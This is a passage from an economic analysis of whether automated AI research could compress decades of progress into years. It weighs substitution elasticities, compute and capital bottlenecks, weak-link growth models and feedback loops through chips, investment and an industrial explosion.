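On this path, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a σ of just under 0.89. The previous calculation showed that the forecast still holds with a large error in the cost share, but a fall in σ from 1 to 0.8 cuts progress by almost two thirds. Having several powers of ten more AI researchers than needed doesn't prevent this loss once R is near its ceiling.

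Even the lower rows show unusually fast progress. At σ = 0.8, nearly sixty years of progress would arrive in ten with no new equipment. With L at ten million, a fairly small increase in equipment (K), about 6.5-fold over the decade, would then lift R to 620 and restore the original claim. At σ = 0.5, K would have to grow about 190-fold.

For comparison with these thresholds, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ between research capital and research labour at 0.7 to 0.8. They used American data from 1968 to 2019 and measured research output by patent applications. One of their two preferred versions sets capital's share at a third and gives a σ of 0.79, which would let progress speed up at most about 23-fold with fixed capital. The other estimates the share at 0.42 and gives a σ of 0.76, which would limit the speed-up to only about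 8-fold. When they measured output by growth in total factor productivity, which is closer to the A in this model, the best-fitting versions gave a σ of about 0.6. The maximum speed-up would then be between two- and fourfold.

These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a century of technology in a decade on fixed capital, though they would if taken at face value. The margin of error around the 0.76 is about 0.64 to 0.88, and simpler versions of the model, which fitted the data worse, gave values as far apart as 0.74 and 2.5. The preferred versions let the productivity of research capital rise and fall in a long wave, and this unexplained wave accounts for the main swings in patenting over the period.

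The capital series is also an imperfect measure of laboratory equipment. Growiec and colleagues built it from research investment in the American national accounts, which count research spending, including researchers' pay, as investment. Much of what they call capital is therefore the accumulated result of past thinking. If later research depends on that stock, AI systems could add to it by thinking, so it would limit them less than a shortage of instruments would. The study is evidence against assuming σ = 1, but it is weaker evidence about microscopes and pilot plants than its title suggests.

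### When extra researchers run out of parallel work

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains another challenge, which the paper credits to the economist Phil Trammell. The obstacle is time. A growing population of AI researchers would first do the tasks that many of them can work on at once. As those ran out, more of the remaining work would be steps that must be done in order, such as experiments whose design depends on the last result. Each further multiplication of the workforce would then help less than the one before.

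A power function with λ fixed at 0.75 cannot represent this, since it gives the same proportional gain from every doubling. The alternative makes progress rise with the logarithm of research effort:

growth of A = θ · ln(R)

The constant θ sets the scale. The units of R are chosen so that, at the start, a 1 per cent increase in effort still speeds up progress by 0.75 per cent. For this function the elasticity is 1/ln(R), so ln(R) has to start at 1.33. Multiplying R by ten million adds 16.1 to the logarithm, and the pace rises by a factor of

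(1.33 + 16.1) / 1.33 ≈ 13

If growth starts at 1.5 per cent a year, it reaches 19.6 per cent. Under the power function, the same rise in effort would speed up progress about 180,000-fold before allowing for increasing difficulty. The two functions give the same results for small changes from today's level of effort.

Thirteenfold is still more than tenfold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the case is no longer clear. The alternative leaves out increasing difficulty, and growth reaches 19.6 per cent only once effort has risen by the full factor of ten million. A tenfold pace takes about 160,000 times the starting effort, which a workforce growing fivefold a year reaches after seven and a half years. The decade would contain about seventy years of progress. Restoring increasing difficulty, with β = 2.4, reduces this to between 35 and 40 years.

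These last figures are also new calculations from the paper's parameters. They are close to the CES results for σ between 0.7 and 0.8, although the logarithmic version has no ceiling and treats research effort as a single input. The obstacle in the logarithmic version is also harder to remove, because it is a series of experiments that must each wait for the one before. More equipment would raise a ceiling caused by scarce capital, but it would not shorten this series, and faster thinking would shorten only the pauses between experiments.

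### Extrapolating today's cost share

The correction for physical inputs treats 0.7, a share of spending, as an elasticity. This is reasonable for small changes. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs and pay for each according to what it adds, then a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes 70 per cent of the budget raises output by about 0.7 per cent. The Cobb–Douglas function adds the assumption that this elasticity stays the same however plentiful the input becomes.

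At other values of σ it does change. The following table shows the percentage by which a further 1 per cent of cognitive labour would raise R as L grows and K stays fixed. Every row starts at 0.7.

| σ | At the start | L ten times higher | L a thousand times higher | L ten million times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
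| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Today's accounts give only the first column, in which the rows are identical. The forecast depends on the last.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu and colleagues also assumed that σ = 1, but in a model where research capital grows much faster than the number of scientists. They note that if scientists are harder to replace than this assumes, research will be less capital-intensive than their estimates imply. This is because an abundant input loses its share when σ is below 1. The abundant input is equipment in their model and cognitive labour in MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

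Even the starting value of 0.7 is uncertain. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, salaries and benefits made up 53 per cent of what American companies spent on their own research in 2022. Adding pay in company shares and temporary staff brings labour to 68 per cent, which supports the 0.7. In the center's equivalent figures for 2021, labour's share was 69 per cent overall, 63 per cent in manufacturing and 58 per cent among makers of semiconductor machinery. These figures include technicians' pay for manual work, so cognitive labour's share is lower. On the other hand, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, AI could take over some of what companies now buy from outside. Neither adjustment would overturn their result at σ = 1.

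It is hard to infer σ from the historical record because the mix of research inputs has changed very little. If the mix had changed a great deal while labour's share of the cost stayed the same, σ would have to be close to 1. But the growth rates that Growiec and colleagues report imply that research capital per researcher only roughly doubled between 1968 and 2019. Starting from a labour share of 70 per cent, a doubling would leave the share unchanged if σ were 1 and raise it to between 73 and 74 per cent if σ were 0.8. That difference is smaller than the ten percentage points by which the 2022 figure changes depending on whether pay in company shares is counted. The doubling also gave each researcher more equipment, whereas the forecast is for about ten million times as much thinking with the same equipment.

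The values of λ and β have a related weakness. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, and found that it had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. The spending covers laboratories as well as salaries, so the series can't separate capital from labour, and a 23-fold rise over some eighty years is limited evidence for the effects of a ten-million-fold rise in ten years.

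MacAskill and Moorhouse's first reason gives some support for a high σ in the economy as a whole. Even if σ were 0.6 in every field, research could move from fields that need scarce equipment to fields that don't, so total output would respond more to extra thinking than output in any single field would. But this helps only to the extent that people will accept one field's products in place of another's. Cheaper software can partly replace a better machine tool, but it is a poor substitute for a new drug.

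## The case that research capital sets the pace

The forecasts for software and for technology in general depend on σ being close to 1. Economists who have measured how easily labour replaces capital in other activities usually find lower values. If the same is true of research, the supply of computers, instruments and physical labour limits how fast it can go, however much thinking AI systems do.

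### Why experiments might hold back AI research

Machine learning researchers can't work out on paper whether a new training method will beat the old one, so they have to train a model with it and measure the result, which uses chips. Good researchers waste fewer trials, but a fixed stock of chips limits how much even the best possible set of experiments can achieve. Once a laboratory is running that set, adding another million researchers would not speed up its progress.

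Progress would slow at that point, because ideas get harder to find and each gain takes more experiments than the last, while the number of experiments can no longer rise. Some ideas also have to be tested near the scale of the largest models, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. If a convincing test takes 1 per cent of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory can run only a hundred such tests at a time, however many researchers it has.

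Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett quantify this compute-bottleneck objection in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They set σ to 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. They knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, though Whitfill and Wu have since tried to produce one.

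The essay doesn't show the calculation, but the growth model gives a similar answer if an explosion "ends" when progress stops speeding up. Suppose, as Davidson and Houlden do, that thinking and experiments start with equal weights. A 1 per cent rise in L then raises R by 0.5 per cent at first, and by less and less as thinking becomes abundant. On fixed capital, progress speeds up only while that figure is above 0.5/r, where r is the returns to software research measured at the starting mix. This continues until L has grown by a factor of

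(2r − 1)^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.7 and r at Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, the factor is only 2.2. It stays below ten for any r up to about 1.8.

Erdil and Barnett also offer two pieces of evidence from the history of research. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but, as Erdil and Barnett admit, it can't show how well extra researchers might have replaced those experiments. They also point out that programmers' libraries, coding assistants and labour-saving instruments have already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. This evidence is weaker because people still did the rest of the thinking, so the limit may have been human attention rather than equipment.

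### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note. He had heard that economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. He gives seven reasons to think the estimates are a poor guide to AI research.

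Two of them only weaken confidence in the borrowed numbers. σ is hard to estimate because other things change along with the mix of inputs. The estimates also often come from settings where the amount of labour per unit of capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Both points are fair, but they don't show that σ is higher than estimated, and it could just as well fall at extreme ratios.

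Davidson's next argument does favour a higher value of σ. Studies covering longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, and Cobb–Douglas, the case σ = 1, describes long-run growth well. In 2003 Charles Jones suggested an explanation. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but over the years firms invent ways of working that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once. But laboratories would have to test the new ways of working, which also takes experiments.

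He adds an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI systems work through an experiment's arithmetic by reasoning alone, and concedes that it could never happen in practice. It also wouldn't make an explosion possible on a fixed stock of computers, because AI systems run on chips, and imitating an experiment by reasoning would use far more chips than running it.

The economists' estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six times. If they are right, a σ of 0.7 with equal weights is too low, because it limits the speed-up to five times, which is less than human talent alone could achieve. But the survey had only eight respondents, and they were guessing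 about a situation none of them had seen.

Only one of the seven replies works at any σ, and Eth and Davidson had already made it. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given capability. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles both the number of useful experiments and the number of AI researchers, L and K rise together, R rises in proportion to both, and there is no ceiling. The condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1, because past estimates of r already include whatever help better algorithms gave to experiments.

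A sceptic will answer that only the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models matters, and that this number stays fixed. Davidson strengthens the reply he makes with Houlden by pointing out that the number fell substantially over the past ten years, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good reply to the view that only the very largest experiments matter. But total computing power for experiments was growing severalfold a year over the same period, so researchers could keep running more and bigger tests below the top scale, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips.

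Davidson puts more weight on a thought experiment in which trillions of the best possible AI researchers arrive today, but no new chips. He finds it implausible that software progress would speed up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up less than thirtyfold. These researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner, think of better ideas and make every layer of code more efficient. A washing-machine factory offers few similar opportunities. A maximum speed-up of thirty times corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, so he concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

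This argument derives a value of σ from a hunch about speed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could have a different hunch. His derivation also ignores duplicated work, because it treats the pace of progress as proportional to R. With the λ of 0.6 that he and Houlden used, R would have to rise 290-fold to make progress 30 times faster, which requires a σ of 0.89. With the same λ and a σ of 0.83, the pace could never rise more than eightfold.

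His last reply, which he ranks highest, is that there are several ways to improve AI and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. Each way has its own σ, and a laboratory would choose the most favourable. This helps as long as the chosen way keeps yielding gains through several powers of ten. Better tools around an existing model, for example, may need few experiments, but nobody has shown that they can yield gains for that long.

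Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as software improvements worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, made within a year and with no new hardware. That is about five years of recent progress from software and hardware combined, so progress that year could fall short of the definition and still be very fast.

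He also expects bottlenecks to make little difference early on, because σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 give broadly similar results until cognitive labour has grown more than about a thousandfold. The next table tests this at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, when there is 900 times as much cognitive labour as before. It uses equal weights and a fixed K, and assumes that better algorithms make no extra experiments possible beyond those already reflected in past estimates of r.

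| σ | Ceiling on R | R after a 900-fold rise in L | r needed for further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 30 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

Davidson is roughly right about the size of the first jump, since research effort still rises tenfold at σ = 0.83. But σ makes a large difference to whether progress then keeps accelerating. Davidson and Houlden let r start between 0.4 and 3.6. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which fits their 60 per cent chance of an r above 1, the chance of further acceleration falls to about 40 per cent at σ = 0.91 and 18 per cent at σ = 0.83. Even if r starts at 3.6, the acceleration at σ = 0.83 would stop once software had improved another tenfold.

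A σ slightly below 1 therefore weakens the feedback loop considerably, but not the initial burst. So Davidson's case for self-sustaining acceleration depends more on whether the number of useful experiments grows as software improves than on his guess about σ.

### Research compared with broad automation

Erdil and Barnett's Epoch AI essay is mainly about the economy as a whole. They argue that AI will raise living standards mostly by doing ordinary work, because research has contributed less to growth than people assume and depends on much besides researchers. AI executives such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis expect most of the gain to come from faster research.

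The evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour among its causes. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Capital deepening, meaning more equipment for each worker, accounts for about half of this. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points of that to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 points or so to public research. Private research therefore explains about a tenth of labour productivity growth, and all research about a fifth. The rest comes from capital deepening and things like better management, practice on the job and the spread of known techniques.

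Companies also spend more on capital than on research. American investment in capital is about $5 trillion a year, compared with about $1 trillion for private research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6, about five times the elasticity with respect to research, and that the country spends twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They infer that automating labour in general would be worth far more than automating research labour alone. The larger economy would then reinvest its output in more capital, and growth might become ten or more times faster than today.

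This accounting is persuasive about the past, and about the value of automating all labour compared with automating only research. It is weaker evidence about where a limited number of AI workers would help most. If another input receives twenty times as much spending as research but has only five times the elasticity, an extra worker adds about four times as much in research as elsewhere. The true advantage is smaller, because the research elasticity covers equipment as well as people. Erdil and Barnett would also need σ to estimate what a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour would do, because research's average contribution in an era of slowly growing budgets can't show this.

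They also argue that research will be hard to automate. They used an American occupational survey to list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, which are physical work, but also planning studies of disease, which mostly isn't. They counted long projects, teamwork and complicated software, as well as physical work, as requiring more than abstract reasoning. AI may learn to do the first three without any new equipment, so the list overstates how much of the job depends on capital.

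The prediction that AI will automate ordinary jobs first and research last may not hold for AI research. Salaries in the field are high enough to justify AI systems that are expensive to run. Researchers can discard failed attempts, so unlike surgeons, they can use a system that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies understand it well and own detailed records of it to train on. Exceptional ability probably also matters more in research than in most jobs. These factors don't change the need for experiments, but they mean AI research could speed up before the rest of the economy changes much.

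The essay also measures value by output, although a cure for a common cancer might add little to national income and still matter more to people than many percentage points of growth. It considers feedback through AI software and through the whole economy, but not the intermediate case in which AI speeds up chip research.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies to AI the old idea that slow-moving parts of an economy hold back the fast ones. It draws on Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards activities whose productivity grows slowly, until those activities determine the growth of the whole economy. Growth may then depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Explosive growth is still possible in the paper's model, for example if AI fully automates the production of both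 goods and ideas.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to this idea. His example is the growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which is fitted to American data and is the most detailed version of the idea. The model's numbers are preliminary and have changed between drafts. Those below come from the March 2026 draft unless stated otherwise.

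Production in this model consists of a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms hand it to machines once that becomes cheaper:

output of a task = machine productivity × capital used + human productivity × labour used

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements. A company that can design a telephone instantly still has to make, ship and sell it. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Capital includes all machinery, and labour includes all human work.

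They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for some share of spending, and nothing else changed:

rise in output = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the ceiling formula again, with the untouched tasks in place of research capital. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5. If all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

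If cognitive labour accounts for 70 per cent of research spending, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, and σ is 0.3, the same formula implies that an infinite supply of it would raise research effort by only about 70 per cent. In that case, fitting a century of progress into a decade would also require far more equipment and many more technicians.

Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and separate studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures set an upper limit on σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to a change in costs by switching a task from people to machines. But they are estimates for whole industries, not for research.

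Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3 per cent, even though computing power has become vastly more abundant. That fits a σ below 1, but the drop is small. If, for illustration, effective computing power grew a thousandfold relative to output over that time, the drop would imply a σ of 0.95, whereas at σ = 0.3 the share would have fallen almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti can explain the small drop, since in their model computers keep taking over new tasks, which supports their share. But a σ near 1 with no new tasks fits the same figures, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

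The model also requires an estimate of how quickly machines have taken over tasks, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. On these estimates, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs between 1950 and 2023. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of total factor productivity growth would have been lost. These findings are sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower limit on the gap drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

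Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at constant growth (19 per cent in the January 2026 draft). In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some of the essential tasks.

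The two cases differ in the strength of the feedback from output to ideas, to automation and back to output. Jones and Tonetti approximate it by

feedback = (growth of human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

and growth explodes if it is above 1. Human productivity on a task grows by 0.5 per cent a year and output initially by 3 per cent. The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 1.7 per cent in the business case and 4 per cent in the computer case. The feedback comes to about 1 and 2. So the cautious forecast sits almost exactly on the border between steady growth and an explosion, and the figure that puts it there came from ChatGPT. With σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the feedback would be 1.3.

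In slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) shows growth reaching 13 per cent in the faster case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040 and calls it too slow, forecasting at least 30 per cent by then. The disagreement is mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030, and says that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Shortages of energy and other inputs would remain, but machines would relieve them. The forecast assumes that AI's rapid gains on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones, and the post offers little evidence for this. But it correctly identifies people as the scarce input in the model, in which capital is the part that improves quickly.

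Jones and Tonetti give only qualified support to the view that research capital sets the pace. Their weak links include technicians' hands, which count as equipment for this question, but also kindergarten teaching and delicate business negotiations, which have little to do with research. The model also assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy and receives a fixed share of its output. By assumption, then, research can't accelerate while ordinary production stays as it is. Eth and Davidson predict that it will, so the simulations aren't evidence against them.

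### Thinking and physical work as complements

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu reach a similar conclusion in a 2025 Brookings paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They use a simpler division of the economy into an intelligence sector, where AI can take over from people, and a physical sector. If the two are complements, with σ below 1, further intelligence adds less and less to output while the physical sector stays the same size. They call this intelligence saturation. It would not occur with σ at 1 or above, and the argument gives no independent reason to believe that σ is below 1.

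Jakub Growiec's hardware–software framework divides the inputs to production differently. Hardware is whatever performs physical action, including muscles, machine tools and computer chips. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, whether a human mind or a program. Growiec assumes that people and machines can replace each other within each group, but that hardware and software are complements. Output can therefore remain limited by hardware even if AI takes over all the thinking. Full automation of both hardware and software removes human labour as a constraint, and growth then depends on how fast machines can produce more machines. The framework suits AI research well because it treats chips as physical objects that have to be made, even when they run software that does the thinking.

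### Slowing an explosion and preventing one

Arguments about bottlenecks often conflate the claim that a capital bottleneck would slow an explosion with the claim that it would prevent one. The second claim is correct for AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a σ below 1, since progress can't accelerate for ever, but it could still accelerate a great deal first.

The table assumes that unlimited AI researchers arrive at once, so that R jumps to its ceiling and stays there. It uses Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 (which corresponds to their median r of 1.2) and equal weights. It compares the resulting improvement in software with the recent trend of one doubling every six months, which human researchers achieved with a growing supply of chips.

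| Years since the start | Software improvement at σ = 0.71 | Software improvement at σ = 0.83 | Recent trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15-fold | 200-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 | 240-fold | 7,500-fold | 64-fold |
| 5 | 1,200-fold | 49,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10 | 14,000-fold | 680,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

At σ = 0.71, roughly the manufacturing value that Erdil and Barnett use, software gets well ahead of the trend at first but falls behind it after just over five years. At σ = 0.83, it stays ahead for about nine and a half years. Neither case is an intelligence explosion, but a 200-fold improvement in one year, which would take nearly four years at the recent pace, would still be a large shock to anyone who had relied on bottlenecks to keep progress gradual.

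In the wider economy, where capital can grow, the claim is usually that bottlenecks delay explosive growth. Jones writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which postpones the large gains. One of his slides for the May talk reads "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the computer case, a simplified formula that treats the whole economy as a single growing quantity gives an explosion after about 23 years, while the full simulation, which includes weak links, gives one after about 40. In other growth models, fast enough automation can overcome this kind of bottleneck altogether.

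Weak links can prevent an explosion permanently only if machines can never do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti also simulate a version in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually drops to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5 per cent a year. Yet in the business case, incomes over the next 75 years follow almost the same path as in the version where machines take over every task. Growth figures from the coming decades would therefore be little help in telling a permanent limit from a temporary one.

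The limit on AI research in the table is temporary in another sense, because it holds only while the stock of chips stays fixed. A fixed stock is a reasonable simplification for one year, but over five or ten years factories would keep making chips, and AI systems might help build more factories.

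## The case that the capital will grow as part of the process

People who hold the third view accept that research needs capital, but they expect AI to help pay for it. Better AI raises output, and some of that output goes into chips, laboratories and factories, which speeds up research. The dispute is then about whether the capital would arrive soon enough to keep an acceleration going.

Growth in the chip stock makes little difference at first but a large difference later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for unlimited AI researchers at σ = 0.71, with the same λ, β and equal weights, but lets experimental compute grow.

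| Years since the start | Software improvement, fixed chips | Chips double every year | Chips grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15-fold | 24-fold | 35-fold |
| 3 | 240-fold | 2,200-fold | 17,000-fold |
| 5 | 1,200-fold | 94,000-fold | 5,700,000-fold |

The fastest chip growth little more than doubles the improvement after one year, but multiplies it nearly 5,000-fold after five. Progress still doesn't accelerate in any column. With chips growing 3.3-fold a year, software progress starts at nearly six doublings a year and settles at about four. For progress to keep accelerating, the growth of the chip stock has to speed up too, which means AI progress has to feed back into investment.

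### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Better software, for example, helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software research. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research inputs.

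Their condition for explosive growth adds up the effects of all these loops. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software leads in the long run to a further 0.7 per cent through software research, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. On its own, this loop fades. Suppose the equivalent figure for hardware is 0.5, so that it fades too. Now add the links between them. Better software raises hardware by 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent, and better hardware raises software by 0.5 per cent. With two sectors, growth explodes if

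software-to-hardware effect × hardware-to-software effect > (1 − software loop) × (1 − hardware loop)

In this illustration, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so growth explodes with the two sectors together, although it would not with either alone. With more sectors, the calculation uses a matrix of all these effects. Its dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which a general improvement grows each time it passes through the whole network, and growth explodes if that factor is above 1.

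In one of their simulations, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work elsewhere. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite growth. Jones and Tonetti's faster case takes about 40 years.

The simulation starts from those levels of automation and doesn't predict when AI will reach them. The six-year figure doesn't by itself show that the economic loop contributed much, because fully automated software research can explode alone if r is above 1. Automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere would add little if tasks were strong complements. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, making 5 per cent of tasks infinitely productive raises output by about 2 per cent.

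Most of the acceleration would also come late. In the simplest equation that reaches a singularity after six years, the growth rate is twice its initial value after three years, four times after four and a half, and twelve times after five and a half. A factory that takes two years to build would be ready by the singularity only if construction began before the growth rate had quadrupled.

Capital that grows with AI weakens the bottleneck objection. If output pays for more equipment, capital catches up with the extra cognitive labour, which becomes useful again even when σ is below 1. Only an essential input that stays outside every feedback loop, like the permanently human tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, could then prevent an explosion.

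### What the economic loops add to the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to a single AI sector and divide the feedback into three channels. Growth in algorithmic efficiency accelerates without outside help if the channels' combined strength is above 1.

The core channel is the software loop that Eth and Davidson describe. In the indirect economic channel, capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make the next AI more capable. In the direct economic channel, that output pays for compute for experiments and inference, which speeds up the search for algorithms.

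With Davidson and Houlden's equal weights for cognitive labour and experiments, the condition takes a simple form. Let capabilities rise in proportion to both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, leave out data, and let y be the percentage by which output rises when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Then progress accelerates if

r + y + (2r × y) > 1

The first term is the software loop, the second runs through training compute, and the third runs through research compute. The table shows how large y must be when the software loop is too weak on its own.

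| Returns to software research, r | Smallest y that gives acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |

These thresholds are low, and whether AI already meets them depends on what "output" means. Cunningham and colleagues allow it to mean either national output or the revenue of one AI company. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold, so capabilities on this measure have risen 12- to 15-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of capability growth gives a y of about 0.4, which meets the threshold in every row of the table.

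That figure is too high, because revenue also grew as customers learned to use AI and companies bought more chips to serve them. For the whole economy, y is far smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If capabilities keep growing at the same pace, that forecast implies a y of about 0.001.

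The larger figure applies while an AI company is small compared with the economy, because it can buy more chips without raising their price much and investors can move money to it from other uses. Once AI companies account for a large part of all investment, they can't expand much faster than the economy does, so the smaller figure applies. The smaller figure could rise a great deal by then. If AI and robots did all work, y might approach 0.6, Erdil and Barnett's estimate of the elasticity of output with respect to labour. The condition would then hold for any r above about 0.2.

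The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon, and it treats each extra dollar of output as if it became capital without delay. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect these loops to be slower. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, or sooner. But to turn a better model into more computing power, it has to find customers, raise money, order chips, and wait for a data centre with a power supply.

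### The industrial explosion

For technology in general, the missing capital includes instruments, pilot plants and technicians' manual labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that these would grow too, in what it calls an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained rise in the growth of physical production. Until now, every factory has needed people, so adding machines alone has brought diminishing returns. If AI and robots could do almost all skilled work, machines could mine the materials, make the parts and build more factories. Doubling the number of factories and robots would at least double output, and would more than double it if the larger AI population also found better methods.

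MacAskill and Moorhouse give two calculations of how fast this might go. In the first, they assume that automated factories can build as many new factories in two years as already exist, and that three quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods. The stock of factories then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years.

They base the two years on construction times of one to three years for power stations and high-tech factories. But construction time doesn't measure how much a factory can produce in the meantime. A car plant that took one year to build may need ten years of its own output to pay for the machine tools, steel and electricity that a second plant requires. In that case the number of factories would double far more slowly than every two years, however fast the builders worked. The doubling time also depends on the share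 of factories that build other factories. If that share is one half instead of three quarters, the doubling time rises to 3.4 years, and if it is one quarter, to 6.2 years.

An estimate that includes the suppliers gives faster growth. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview, the researcher Damon Binder uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that an economy that reproduced itself with free labour could double about once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* also puts the doubling time of fully automated robot factories at about a year with current physical technology. These figures address the objection about suppliers, but they apply to an economy that already has capable robots for every job.

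Before that stage, *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. This is a strong claim because, if cognitive work is a third of the economy and only the supply of cognitive work changes, Jones and Tonetti's formula allows a tenfold rise only when σ is at least 0.85. New equipment and better technology could make up some of the difference, but they also take time to build.

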